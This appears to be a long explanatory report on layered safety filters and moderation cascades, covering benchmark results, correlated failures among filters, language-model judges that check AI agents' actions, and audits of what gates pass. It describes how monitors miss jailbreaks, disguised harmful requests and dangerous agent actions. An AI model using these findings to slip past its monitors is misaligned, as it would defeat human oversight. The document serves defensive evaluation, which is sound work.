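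The question put to the models may explain part of that gap. Waibl and colleagues asked general models only whether a prompt was harmful, and a person who writes about suicide may be in danger even if no one would call the text harmful. Longer instructions raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10 points but lowered that of GPT-5.2 by 4 to 8.

Because BELLS-O weights every kind of harm equally, its overall figures will not match the recall of a service with a different mix of harms. For a crisis line, where most dangerous messages might concern self-harm, GPT-5.2's 67% on self-harm is a better guide than its 90% overall.

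### Harms outside the training data or rules

Microsoft's filter has four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In BELLS-O it detected an average of 87% of the requests in the four corresponding categories. It also did well on harm to minors, which overlaps with sexual content. In the remaining six categories, including hacking and fraud, it averaged 25%. These figures come from a single run, and the filter was not designed to cover those six categories. But if an operator used it as a general gate in front of a stronger model, the stronger model would never receive three-quarters of the harmful requests in them.

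*Escalate or Close* separates the effect of novelty from the difficulty of the category, which comparing different categories can't do. It studies web security rather than moderation. The three researchers who wrote it work at Wrocław University of Science and Technology and list no affiliation with the makers of the models they tested. The paper has no statement on funding or competing interests.

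The researchers used seven families of attack. In one of them, path traversal, the attacker puts sequences such as "../" into a request to get out of a website's public folder and read private files. The researchers removed one family at a time from the data used to train the gate, calibrate it and set its thresholds. Then they measured how much of that family the gate still forwarded to a slower tier when it could forward at most about 5% of harmless requests.

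They also had to repair the test data. Every attack in the original collection used the same request template, so a classifier could separate attacks from normal traffic perfectly from the template alone. The researchers inserted each attack into a real request recorded from a browser, and the same classifier then did no better than chance.

The table gives the percentage of attacks the gates forwarded for three of the seven families, each left out in turn. The last column covers 423 attacks on software flaws from 2025 and 2026, none of which the researchers used to set up the gates.

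| Gate | Path traversal | Log4Shell | Cross-site scripting | Recent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-sequence model, trained on the other families | 3 | 36 | 88 | 41 |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the other families | 56 | 82 | 98 | 68 |
| Hand-written rules | 86 | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Anomaly detector, trained on harmless traffic only | 46 | 60 | 63 | 11 |
| Jev, with no training on this data | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

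The trained gates lost path traversal attacks because their training had excluded that type. When it was included, ModernBERT forwarded 99.8% of the same attacks and the character-sequence model forwarded 97%. But excluding cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers, barely reduced the share of those attacks that ModernBERT forwarded. The loss seems to depend on how closely a new attack resembles the known ones, and an operator cannot check that for an attack nobody has found yet.

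Ordinary testing on known attacks would not have revealed the weakness. The researchers trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data, which excluded path traversal attacks. All ten versions forwarded at least 98.4% of the known attacks, but the share of path traversal attacks they forwarded ranged from 50% to 81%.

Depending on the training run, ModernBERT also gave 37% to 60% of the path traversal attacks less than a 5% probability of being attacks. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger model would let most of those through. In one run, adding a score for how far a request lay from anything in the training data raised the share of path traversal attacks that ModernBERT caught from 81% to 87%. But it lowered the share for Log4Shell, an attack on widely used logging software, from 96% to 92%.

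The losses grow when the slower tier has less capacity. Suppose a website receives ten million requests a day, 10,000 of them path traversal attacks, and the gate may forward only 1% of harmless requests to the slower tier. At the rates in the study, ModernBERT would pass 6,509 of the attacks as harmless and Jev would pass 248. Such losses can continue for a long time. *Escalate or Close* cites earlier research in which attackers exploited undisclosed flaws for an average of 312 days before anyone made them public.

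### A weak gate in front of a strong model

The researchers then built serial cascades in which a lightweight gate forwarded a fifth of the traffic to Jev. Jev alone escalated 99% of the path traversal attacks. That share fell to 79% with ModernBERT as the gate and to 19% with the character-sequence model, which is about what a random gate would have achieved. When their training had included path traversal, both gates had forwarded nearly all of it, even when they could forward much less traffic.

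A gate made of hand-written rules did much better than the anomaly detector in the table, which learns what normal traffic looks like. The gate was the OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection that many websites use. It adds up points for suspicious patterns, and the total is called an "anomaly score", although the gate does no such learning. With this gate in front of Jev, the cascade escalated at least 89% of every family, including 97% of path traversal.

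No one trained the rules on attack data, but their writers knew these kinds of attack. A fairer test is an attack that did not exist when they wrote the rules. An old version of the rule set dates from June 2021, six months before Log4Shell was disclosed. It blocks every Log4Shell attack in the test that arrives in an ordinary parameter, because a rule written for something else happens to match the same punctuation. That rule is not applied to headers, the part of a request that describes the browser, and the old version blocks only 2% of the attacks there.

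The cascade with the rule set in front escalated 73% of the recent attacks, while Jev alone escalated 98%. Authentication bypasses, which often look like ordinary use, account for about a fifth of the difference. One example is a plain password-reset request, which is harmful only if the application mishandles it. The rules gave 80% of these bypasses a score of zero, as they do for most harmless requests. The cascade escalated 29% of the bypasses, while Jev alone escalated 86%. The bus message is hard to catch for a similar reason.

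### Recognising the harm or only its packaging

A gate can have high recall on new attacks without recognising anything harmful in them. The recent attacks came from a security scanner, whose requests look different from normal browsing. To check for this, the researchers replaced the attack in 62 of these requests with something innocent, such as a search term, and left the rest of each request unchanged. Jev still escalated 37% of the innocent versions, far above its 5% allowance, while the rule set escalated 2%.

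Training on older scanner attacks made the problem worse. ModernBERT then forwarded 99% of the recent attacks, but also 89% of the innocent versions. A control model that never read the contents of the parameters forwarded 93% of the attacks and every innocent version. Recall alone would have wrongly suggested that both models had learned to detect new attacks.

BELLS-O finds the same confusion in filters for jailbreaks, which are tricks to get a chatbot to answer a forbidden request. Some of its test prompts put a harmless question inside a typical jailbreak, such as an elaborate role-play. Filters built to detect jailbreaks flagged a median of 50% of these harmless prompts, and general language models flagged 14%. The specialised filter that caught the most jailbreaks, 95%, also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

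An unfamiliar format can also make a gate miss a kind of harm that it would easily recognise in plain text. When Waibl and colleagues drew the letters of harmful requests with keyboard characters, the median system detected 12% of the requests, and 17 of 19 systems detected fewer than half. The other two also flagged most harmless requests drawn the same way.

### Where broad gates do generalise

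Jev's results show that a gate can catch attacks that are missing from the operator's own data. But all seven attack families are public, and Jev's makers do not disclose its training data, which may have included them. Better evidence comes from nine attacks on flaws that became public after Jev's release. Jev escalated all nine, but they were new examples of known kinds of attack, and with so few cases its true escalation rate could be as low as 66%.

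A broad gate such as Jev does less well where harmless traffic looks suspicious. On an older set of artificial web requests, Jev gave 92% of the harmless ones a probability of harm above one half. Within the 5% limit, it could then escalate only 10% of the attacks on directory services, while ModernBERT escalated all of them although its training data contained none. The researchers distrust this dataset because most of its attack families share a telltale pattern, which helps a trained model recognise families it has not seen. Still, a broad gate's performance depends on how well it can distinguish harm from what is normal on a particular service.

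General models given written moderation rules have performed well on policies they were not built for. On 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, the best model tested by Majumdar and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the moderation system Bluesky uses. The best model caught about two-thirds of the violations, but only about 27 of the posts broke the rules, so its recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 48% to 81%.

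Special training for safety did not help there. Llama Guard, which Meta built to detect a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the same posts, while the general model from which Meta developed it scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full text of Bluesky's policy did not close the gap. For the general models, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

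Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev on five moderation datasets, including the offensive tweets from the BERT experiment. Jev matched or beat systems built for the task in several settings, and it generally improved when it also received similar cases that moderators had already decided. Laya, a small open model of the same type, improved less consistently. The added cases often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at distinguishing harmful posts from harmless ones.

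These results weaken the assumption that a gate has to be a narrow model. In *Escalate or Close*, Jev cost about $26 per million requests and typically answered in 0.3 seconds. That is too slow for some uses, but many services could afford to run such a model on every request.

### Harm spread over several messages

A gate that judges one message at a time can miss harm that is spread across several messages, even if it judges each one correctly. Suppose the sender of the bus message had also written, over two weeks, "Do you still finish at six on Thursdays?", "Is your new flat the one above the bakery?" and "Your sister says you're home alone this weekend." No single message breaks a rule, so a perfect single-message gate would pass them all, and its recall in a test on single messages would still be 100%.

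The evidence comes from the questions in combination, and it can build up quickly. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves stalking, and questions like these are three times as common in those conversations as in others. After one question, the odds of stalking rise from 1 in 999 to 3 in 999, a probability of 0.3%. If each further question adds independent evidence, the odds triple each time.

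| Questions considered together | Probability of stalking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 7 | 69% |

Real messages from one person overlap in what they reveal, so the true probability would rise more slowly. But a gate that judges each message separately only ever works with the probability in the first row, however many messages arrive. If its threshold were low enough to catch a 0.3% risk, it would also flag a very large number of harmless questions.

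Unlike the stalker's questions, open abuse that continues over several messages gives the gate another chance to catch it with each message. If a gate had a recall of 60% per message and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of five abusive messages 99% of the time.

The recent tests provide little evidence of how much harm spread across several messages gets through. Waibl and colleagues did not test multi-turn conversations, *Escalate or Close* put one attack in each request although real attacks often arrive in sequences, and Majumdar and colleagues judged single posts. The AEGIS annotators did label whole conversations, some with several turns, so a filter can at least learn from multi-turn examples.

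If a gate rereads the whole conversation whenever a message arrives, a conversation of 20 messages requires 210 message readings instead of 20, unless the system can reuse earlier computation. Access to the whole conversation also doesn't solve the problem, since the probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed conversations that gradually turned harmful three times as often as short, direct requests. If the sender spreads the questions over several accounts, a gate that reads each conversation separately faces the situation in the first row of the table again.

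## Do additional filters catch what the first one misses?

If the first filter misses harmful items, an operator can add another and block anything that either one flags. This approach is called defence in depth. Its best-known illustration is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents in hazardous industries. In the model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up.

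People often use this model to calculate how much several filters will miss together. If three filters each miss 10% of harmful items and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one harmful item in a thousand. But the model doesn't guarantee that the misses are unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, note that practical advice on protecting language models recommends stacking defences on the grounds that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated. They found that work on combined safeguards usually infers this from how different the mechanisms look, without measuring it.

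Software engineers argued about the same assumption in the 1980s. Some hoped to make aircraft and nuclear plant software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking a majority vote.

### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

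Their model carries over directly to filters. For each harmful message x, let θ(x) be the share of all filters of a certain kind that would miss it. If an operator picks two such filters at random, the share of harmful messages that both miss is, on average,

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two filters' miss rates gives the squared mean. The actual rate at which both filters miss a message is higher by the variance, which is zero only if every message is equally hard to catch. In the earlier example of blatant and veiled messages, this variance was the covariance of 0.015.

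Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²) instead of the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

The excess is much larger when a few items are very hard. Suppose that 90% of harmful messages are easy and each filter misses 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each filter misses 82% of those. Suppose also that the filters err independently on any given message. Each filter then misses 10% of harmful messages overall.

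| Filters, any of which can block | Harmful messages that all of them miss | Same figure if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 0.001% |

The second filter helps so little because most of the messages the first one missed are hard. Hard messages make up 10% of the total but 82% of the first filter's misses, so the second filter misses about 68% of what the first one missed. If some messages were so hard that every filter of this kind missed them, adding more of these filters would never catch them.

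Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a more extreme example with invented numbers. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two separately developed programs both fail on 0.37%. Multiplying the single-program failure rate by itself would predict 0.0034%, about a hundredth of the joint failure rate in the example.

Majority votes have the same problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it takes 17 when some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee chose the spread of difficulty themselves because hardly any data existed at the time.

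### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

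Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected under the statistical test if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

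The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them too. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so chance alone would probably have produced no shared failures.

Some of the shared failures came from the same gap in understanding. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle at one of them. They do if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. About half of all the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. When they asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were very similar.

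### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson's process had been too casual, their acceptance tests too few and their program too small. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with formal rules for keeping teams isolated and making their work diverse. The critics pointed to their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

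Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. In their data, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs often caused both to fail on the same input. Two filters can likewise miss the same threat for different reasons. One might not recognize a slang word, and the other might not have the earlier messages.

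They also found no sign that the Los Angeles study had tested for independence. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs, which included one of the critics among its researchers, tested for independence and also rejected it.

Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on whether the failures were independent. They pointed out that nobody had run the controlled comparison needed to determine whether a stricter process would have reduced the shared failures.

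Extra versions improved reliability on average in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. In their reply, they report an average failure rate of about 700 in a million for single programs and about 40 in a million for groups of three that decide by majority. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million. The improvement was therefore large, but far smaller than independent failures would have produced. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were less reliable than some of the single programs.

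### When filters find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the programs come from the same population, so they tend to find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs built by different methods. If θA and θB are the difficulty of an item for filters of two kinds, the share of harmful items that both miss is

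mean of θA × mean of θB + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Two filters can therefore miss less harmful content together than they would if their misses were independent, as long as each tends to catch the content that the other is likely to miss.

Suppose that 10% of harmful messages use code words and another 10% are veiled threats in plain English. One filter misses 82% of the coded messages and 2% of everything else, and the other misses 82% of the veiled threats and 2% of everything else. Each filter still misses 10% overall, as in the earlier example. But together they miss only 0.36% of harmful messages, compared with 6.8% if both filters had the first one's miss rates.

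Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming such a negative covariance in a real system. When Littlewood and Miller compared the programs from the two universities in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the covariance was positive. They found a negative one in a different experiment, but that case was rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues still favor different methods over identical ones, provided that each produces equally reliable programs. They conclude that engineers have to measure how often two particular versions fail together.

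### A rule layer and four language models

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for filters that check AI agents' actions, a task similar to that of Anthropic's auto mode. The test used 1,119 actions, 560 of which a filter should block, such as destructive commands and attempts to expose passwords.

One filter was a set of 174 hand-written rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every filter examined every action, so Yang could count directly how many actions each combination missed.

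In the table, a filter missed an action if it allowed the action or only attached a warning. The expected figures come from multiplying the miss rates.

| Filters | Missed by each alone | All miss, if independent | All miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 10.5%, 17.0% | 0.2% (1 action) | 4.6% (26 actions) |

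Multiplying two filters' individual miss rates gives their joint miss rate almost exactly when the filters are the rules and a judge, but underestimates it by a factor of almost five when both are judges. Sonnet, added as a third judge, caught only three of the 29 actions that Haiku and Opus had both missed.

Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with the beta factor, the share of one component's failures that have a cause which disables the others too. Yang prefers to express the result as a number of independent layers. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the filters' own miss rates, the number is

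ln P / ln g

Two filters score 2 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same items. Under a stricter definition that also counts actions sent to human review as misses, pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4, and the rules paired with a judge scored between 1.9 and 2.1.

The result held when Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Claude models. Individual miss rates changed a great deal. The Sonnet version in the repeat missed 21 actions, whereas the newer version in the main test missed 95. But pairs of judges still scored no more than 1.4, and the rules combined with a judge still scored about 2.

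### A better filter can add nothing

A filter's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the other filters. Yang extended the rules with a cloud computing package, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter definition. Yet the improved rules caught no additional action that any group of three judges had missed. Nearly every action the package newly caught was already caught by all four judges.

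The original rules caught many more of the missed actions. On the stricter definition, the four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions, and adding the rules reduced this to two. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the actions on its own, caught two or three that a given group of three judges had missed.

### Where the rules fail

How well the rules work depends heavily on whether their developers foresaw the danger. On a test set about cloud services and access permissions, which the standard rules do not cover, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions that a filter should block (46 of 87). On the other two test sets, they missed about 6%. Those two sets overstate how well the rules work, because the developers had tuned the rules on one and added rules after finding gaps with the other.

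A filter that misses half of all dangerous actions will also miss about half of those that another filter misses, even if their errors are unrelated. Yang therefore warns against concluding that an operator needs to add only a set of rules.

Yang also created the rule system, and all three test sets come from the same project. As a check, Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team. Each filter missed most of them. On this code, the overlap between what the rules missed and what the judges missed was about midway between independence and full overlap, so the near-perfect multiplication of miss rates in the main test may not carry over to other material. The judges' misses still overlapped more with each other than with the rules' misses.

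Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, even in the main test. Their joint miss rate of 1.3% is based on only seven actions, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 2.6%. The upper end is nearly twice the rate that independence predicts. The interval for the two judges' joint miss rate is about 3.5% to 7.4%, so chance can't explain their overlap.

Yang had also set two formal tests for independence before collecting most of the judges' verdicts again. None of the four pairs, each combining the rules with one judge, passed the main test, usually because the data were too sparse. All four passed the easier test, but two judges whose errors were clearly related also passed it, so Yang rejected it as evidence of independence.

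### Does sending an item to a person count as catching it?

The filters could also answer "review", which sends the action to a human. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other filter. Its miss rate was 1.4% if review counts as a catch, by far the lowest of any filter, but 9.8% if review counts as a miss, only slightly below Opus at 10.9%.

Counting review as a catch changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time making GPT-5.5 look better. For example, of the 26 actions that all three Claude models had missed, GPT-5.5 blocked 13 and sent 8 to a reviewer, so it appeared to catch 21. Its errors also seemed less related to those of the Claude models, which made a judge from another company look more useful than it was.

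Yang's test had no human reviewers, so its data cannot show whether an escalation should count as a catch or a miss. An operator can find out by measuring how many escalated items reviewers stop. If reviewers approve most of the dangerous actions they see, as the testers in Anthropic's August experiment did, an escalation is much closer to a miss than to a catch.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

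In Yang's tests, pairing models from different companies avoided shared errors about as well as pairing two Claude models. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran it on two of the three test sets. When it was paired with a judge from OpenAI or Anthropic, the pair scored between 1.3 and 1.4 independent layers, much the same as the two Claude models. When it was paired with the rules, the score was 1.8.

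Yang cites further evidence from Kim and colleagues, who found in *Correlated errors in large language models* (2025) that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more than half the time. This figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, which is what matters to an operator. Two filters that can only block or pass always give the same wrong answer when they both miss a harmful item. But when models could give many different wrong answers and still tend to choose the same one, it does suggest that they have learned similar things.

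According to Yang's summary of *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* (Goel et al., 2025), models that share more errors are worse at overseeing each other. An operator who uses one language model to check another may therefore get less protection than the accuracy of either model suggests.

### How much is due to the requests themselves?

Shared errors could come from something the filters have in common, such as similar training data, or from some items being harder for any filter. Yang tried to separate these causes by scoring each action's difficulty by how many of the other filters missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which filters went into the score and what counted as a miss. The remainder doesn't prove that the filters share a flaw, because the difficulty score is a rough measure.

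Alotaibi and Ahmed studied the same problem by testing seven safeguards around a small open language model on 100 harmful requests. They argue that researchers often blur three meanings of "failing together", which differ in what stays constant during testing.

| What stays the same | What a shared failure shows |
|---|---|
| The harmful request, with its wording adapted to each safeguard | An adversary can get the same request past either safeguard |
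| The exact input | Both safeguards miss the same message |
| Neither, because the adversary faces the complete system | Harm gets through the system as a whole |

The joint miss rate in the multiplication argument can only be measured by testing the safeguards on the exact same input. Two safeguards can often both fail on the same request without often failing on the same message, because each might catch the wording that got past the other. Neither rate predicts how well the complete system will withstand an adversary. Yang's test used the exact same input for each filter but did not include an adversary who adapted to the filters.

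When Alotaibi and Ahmed held only the request fixed, the failures of different safeguards were correlated, but no pair was measurably more alike than two runs with no safeguards. The average correlation between pairs was 0.585, excluding the strongest safeguard, which blocked nearly everything. Two runs of the same test without safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests were much easier to get answered than others, whether or not a safeguard was present.

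They estimated the effect of difficulty in two ways. Adjusting for how often the unprotected model had answered each request reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a statistical model where difficulty was the only thing the safeguards shared, the correlation would have been 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. On a second language model that refused more requests by itself, difficulty explained about half as large a share of the correlation.

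If difficulty explains most of the overlap, replacing one filter with a different one that reads the same text may not help much. A filter with more context, such as earlier reports about the sender of the bus message, might help more.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested complete systems. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, more harm got through than they had estimated by combining the results for individual safeguards. False alarms were also more common than estimated. The full system refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%. Operators should therefore measure false alarms on the complete system too.

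Ordinary tests are also a poor way to predict whether a pipeline will stop a determined attacker. Attackers who targeted the whole pipeline have defeated systems that had stopped ordinary attacks.

### A second filter that never receives the misses

These results all assume that the extra filter examines every item. The safety system that Littlewood and colleagues analyse has two channels, each with its own sensors and computer, and either can shut down the plant on its own. A filter behind a gate cannot act independently in this way, because it receives only what the gate has flagged.

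Yang's figures show how much the arrangement of the filters matters. The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions and Opus missed 59, including seven that the rules also missed. If either filter can block an action, only those seven get through. If the rules instead act as a gate and Opus reviews only the actions they flag, all 75 that the rules missed get through, including 68 that Opus would have caught. Opus also releases 52 dangerous actions that the rules flagged, so 127 get through in total.

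| Filters | Dangerous actions missed if either can block | Dangerous actions missed if one is a gate for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 127 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 89 |

The pair that works best as layered filters is the worse pair in a serial cascade, because the rules and Opus miss different things.

Because of the recall ceiling, the 75 actions that the rules missed would still get through even if a perfect model replaced Opus or the operator added more models after it. An additional filter can catch what the gate misses only if it also examines items the gate has passed.

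## How can missed cases be counted when nobody looks at what passed?

To calculate a gate's recall, an operator has to know how many harmful items it flagged and how many it passed. Later stages examine everything the gate flags, so the operator can count the harmful items among them with little extra work. Counting the harmful items the gate passed requires a separate audit of items the system has already cleared.

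### Verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. Doctors seldom order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal, so biopsy records include few of the cancers the scan missed, and the scan looks more sensitive than it is. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this *verification bias* in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) explains it with 500 hypothetical patients.

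| Scan result | Patients | Patients with a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | 117 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But 75% of patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only 10% of those with normal scans. The correction assumes that, for each scan result, cancer is as common in patients without a biopsy as in those with one. The 5 cancers found in 40 biopsied patients with normal scans then become 50 among all 400, and the 50 found in patients with abnormal scans become about 67. Recall falls to 57% (67 of 117), and the false alarm rate falls from 42% to 9%.

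A moderation team that checks only flagged items has no figures for the "normal" row. It knows only about the harmful items that the gate caught, so recall calculated from its records is 100%, however many the gate misses.

The correction works only if nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, cancer would probably be more common among them than among the other 360, and the correction would overstate the misses. For the same reason, a moderation team can't check only the passed messages that users complained about and then scale up the result.

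Even a random sample gives an unstable answer if it contains only a few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% after the researchers found no misses among the women they checked. A single miss would have lowered the figure to 70%. The estimate from a heart disease study with 32 known misses was much more stable. It was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

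### How many messages would reviewers have to read?

Suppose a service handles 10 million messages a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are harmful. Its gate flags 2% of all messages and has a recall of 80%, so it flags 8,000 harmful messages and passes 2,000. About one in 4,900 of the 9.8 million passed messages is therefore harmful.

| Passed messages reviewed | Misses expected | 95% range for the gate's recall |
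|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 53% to 97% |
| 49,000 | 10 | 69% to 89% |
| 490,000 | 100 | 77% to 83% |

The ranges assume that reviewers find exactly the expected number of misses and make no mistakes. An audit of 10,000 messages can't distinguish a very good gate from one that loses almost half of all harm. It also has a 13% chance of finding no misses, which would still be compatible with a recall of 69%. At 30 seconds per message, reading 490,000 messages would take one person about two working years.

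Reviewers' mistakes matter more as harm gets rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates how much harmful content its users see. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the content it flags does not break the rule.

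Passed messages are an even harder case. With the same error rate, reviewers of 10,000 passed messages would label about 12 as harmful, but 10 of those would be harmless. An operator who didn't correct for these errors would estimate 11,800 misses a day instead of 2,000, and a recall of 40% instead of 80%.

Statisticians can correct for this. If the labeller has recall r and false alarm rate f,

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

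But here the measured rate is about 0.12% and f is 0.10%, so a small error in f has a large effect. Using 0.11% for f would halve the estimated number of misses. Having specialists re-examine the 12 reported messages is safer and takes only a few minutes. This removes the false finds but doesn't catch harmful messages that the original reviewers overlooked.

OpenAI has the same difficulty estimating how many ChatGPT conversations show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

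### The discarded documents in the Biomet case

Lawyers have a well-developed version of this audit. In American civil cases, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, and a company with millions of files may discard most of them by keyword search before software or people judge the rest. This is a serial cascade with the keyword search as its gate. To check the search, lawyers run an *elusion test*, in which they review a random sample of the discarded documents. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The true rate of relevant documents among those discarded could then be from 0.06% to 0.81%, and recall could be from 83% to 99%.

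In 2013, the parties to lawsuits over Biomet's hip implants disputed such a test. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*, Biomet used keywords to reduce 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, then removed duplicates, leaving 2.5 million. It then used predictive coding, software that learns from lawyers' decisions, to help pick out the relevant ones. The plaintiffs wanted Biomet to start again and run the software on all 19.5 million.

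Biomet estimated from random samples, with 99% confidence, that 0.55% to 1.33% of the discarded documents were relevant, compared with 1.37% to 2.47% of the whole collection. Judge Robert Miller concluded that a new search would find only "a comparatively modest number of documents" and refused to order one unless the plaintiffs paid for it.

Biomet had discarded 15.6 million documents, so even a rate of about 1% meant that many were missed. Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) calculated the recall implied by the court's figures. The table gives its best and worst cases, and the result from the midpoints of both ranges.

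| | Relevant documents in total | Relevant documents discarded | Recall of the keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 481,650 | 85,800 | 82% |
| Midpoints | 374,400 | 146,640 | 61% |
| Worst case | 267,150 | 207,480 | 22% |

Backstop sold predictive coding, so it had a commercial interest in criticising keywords. Its best and worst cases are also unlikely, because each combines opposite ends of two ranges. But even at the midpoints of those ranges, the keywords missed almost four in ten relevant documents. A figure of 75% came up in the case for the share of relevant documents the software found among those it received. If that is right, the whole process found about 46%.

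Morgan Lewis (2013), a law firm, objected that the court had relied on the low rate of relevant documents among those discarded and had not measured recall. The firm estimated that the keywords had retrieved 180,000 to 230,000 relevant documents and missed 86,000 to 210,000, so they might have missed more than they retrieved.

The ruling may still have been right despite these objections. The judge had to decide whether a new search would be worth its cost. Biomet had already spent $1.07 million on finding documents, and starting again would have cost at least another million. A court could accept poor recall for that reason, but it would have to know how poor the recall was.

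Biomet's test was also much easier than an audit of passed messages. Backstop inferred that reviewers had read a little over 4,000 discarded documents, which would have included about 40 relevant ones. In the earlier example, the same number of passed messages would contain less than one miss on average.

### Losses that an elusion test can't find

An elusion test covers only what the gate discarded, so it doesn't count relevant documents that a later stage wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with a hypothetical collection of five million documents. Software ranks the documents, people review those near the top, and nobody reads the rest.

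| Group | Documents | Relevant, according to a second review of a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
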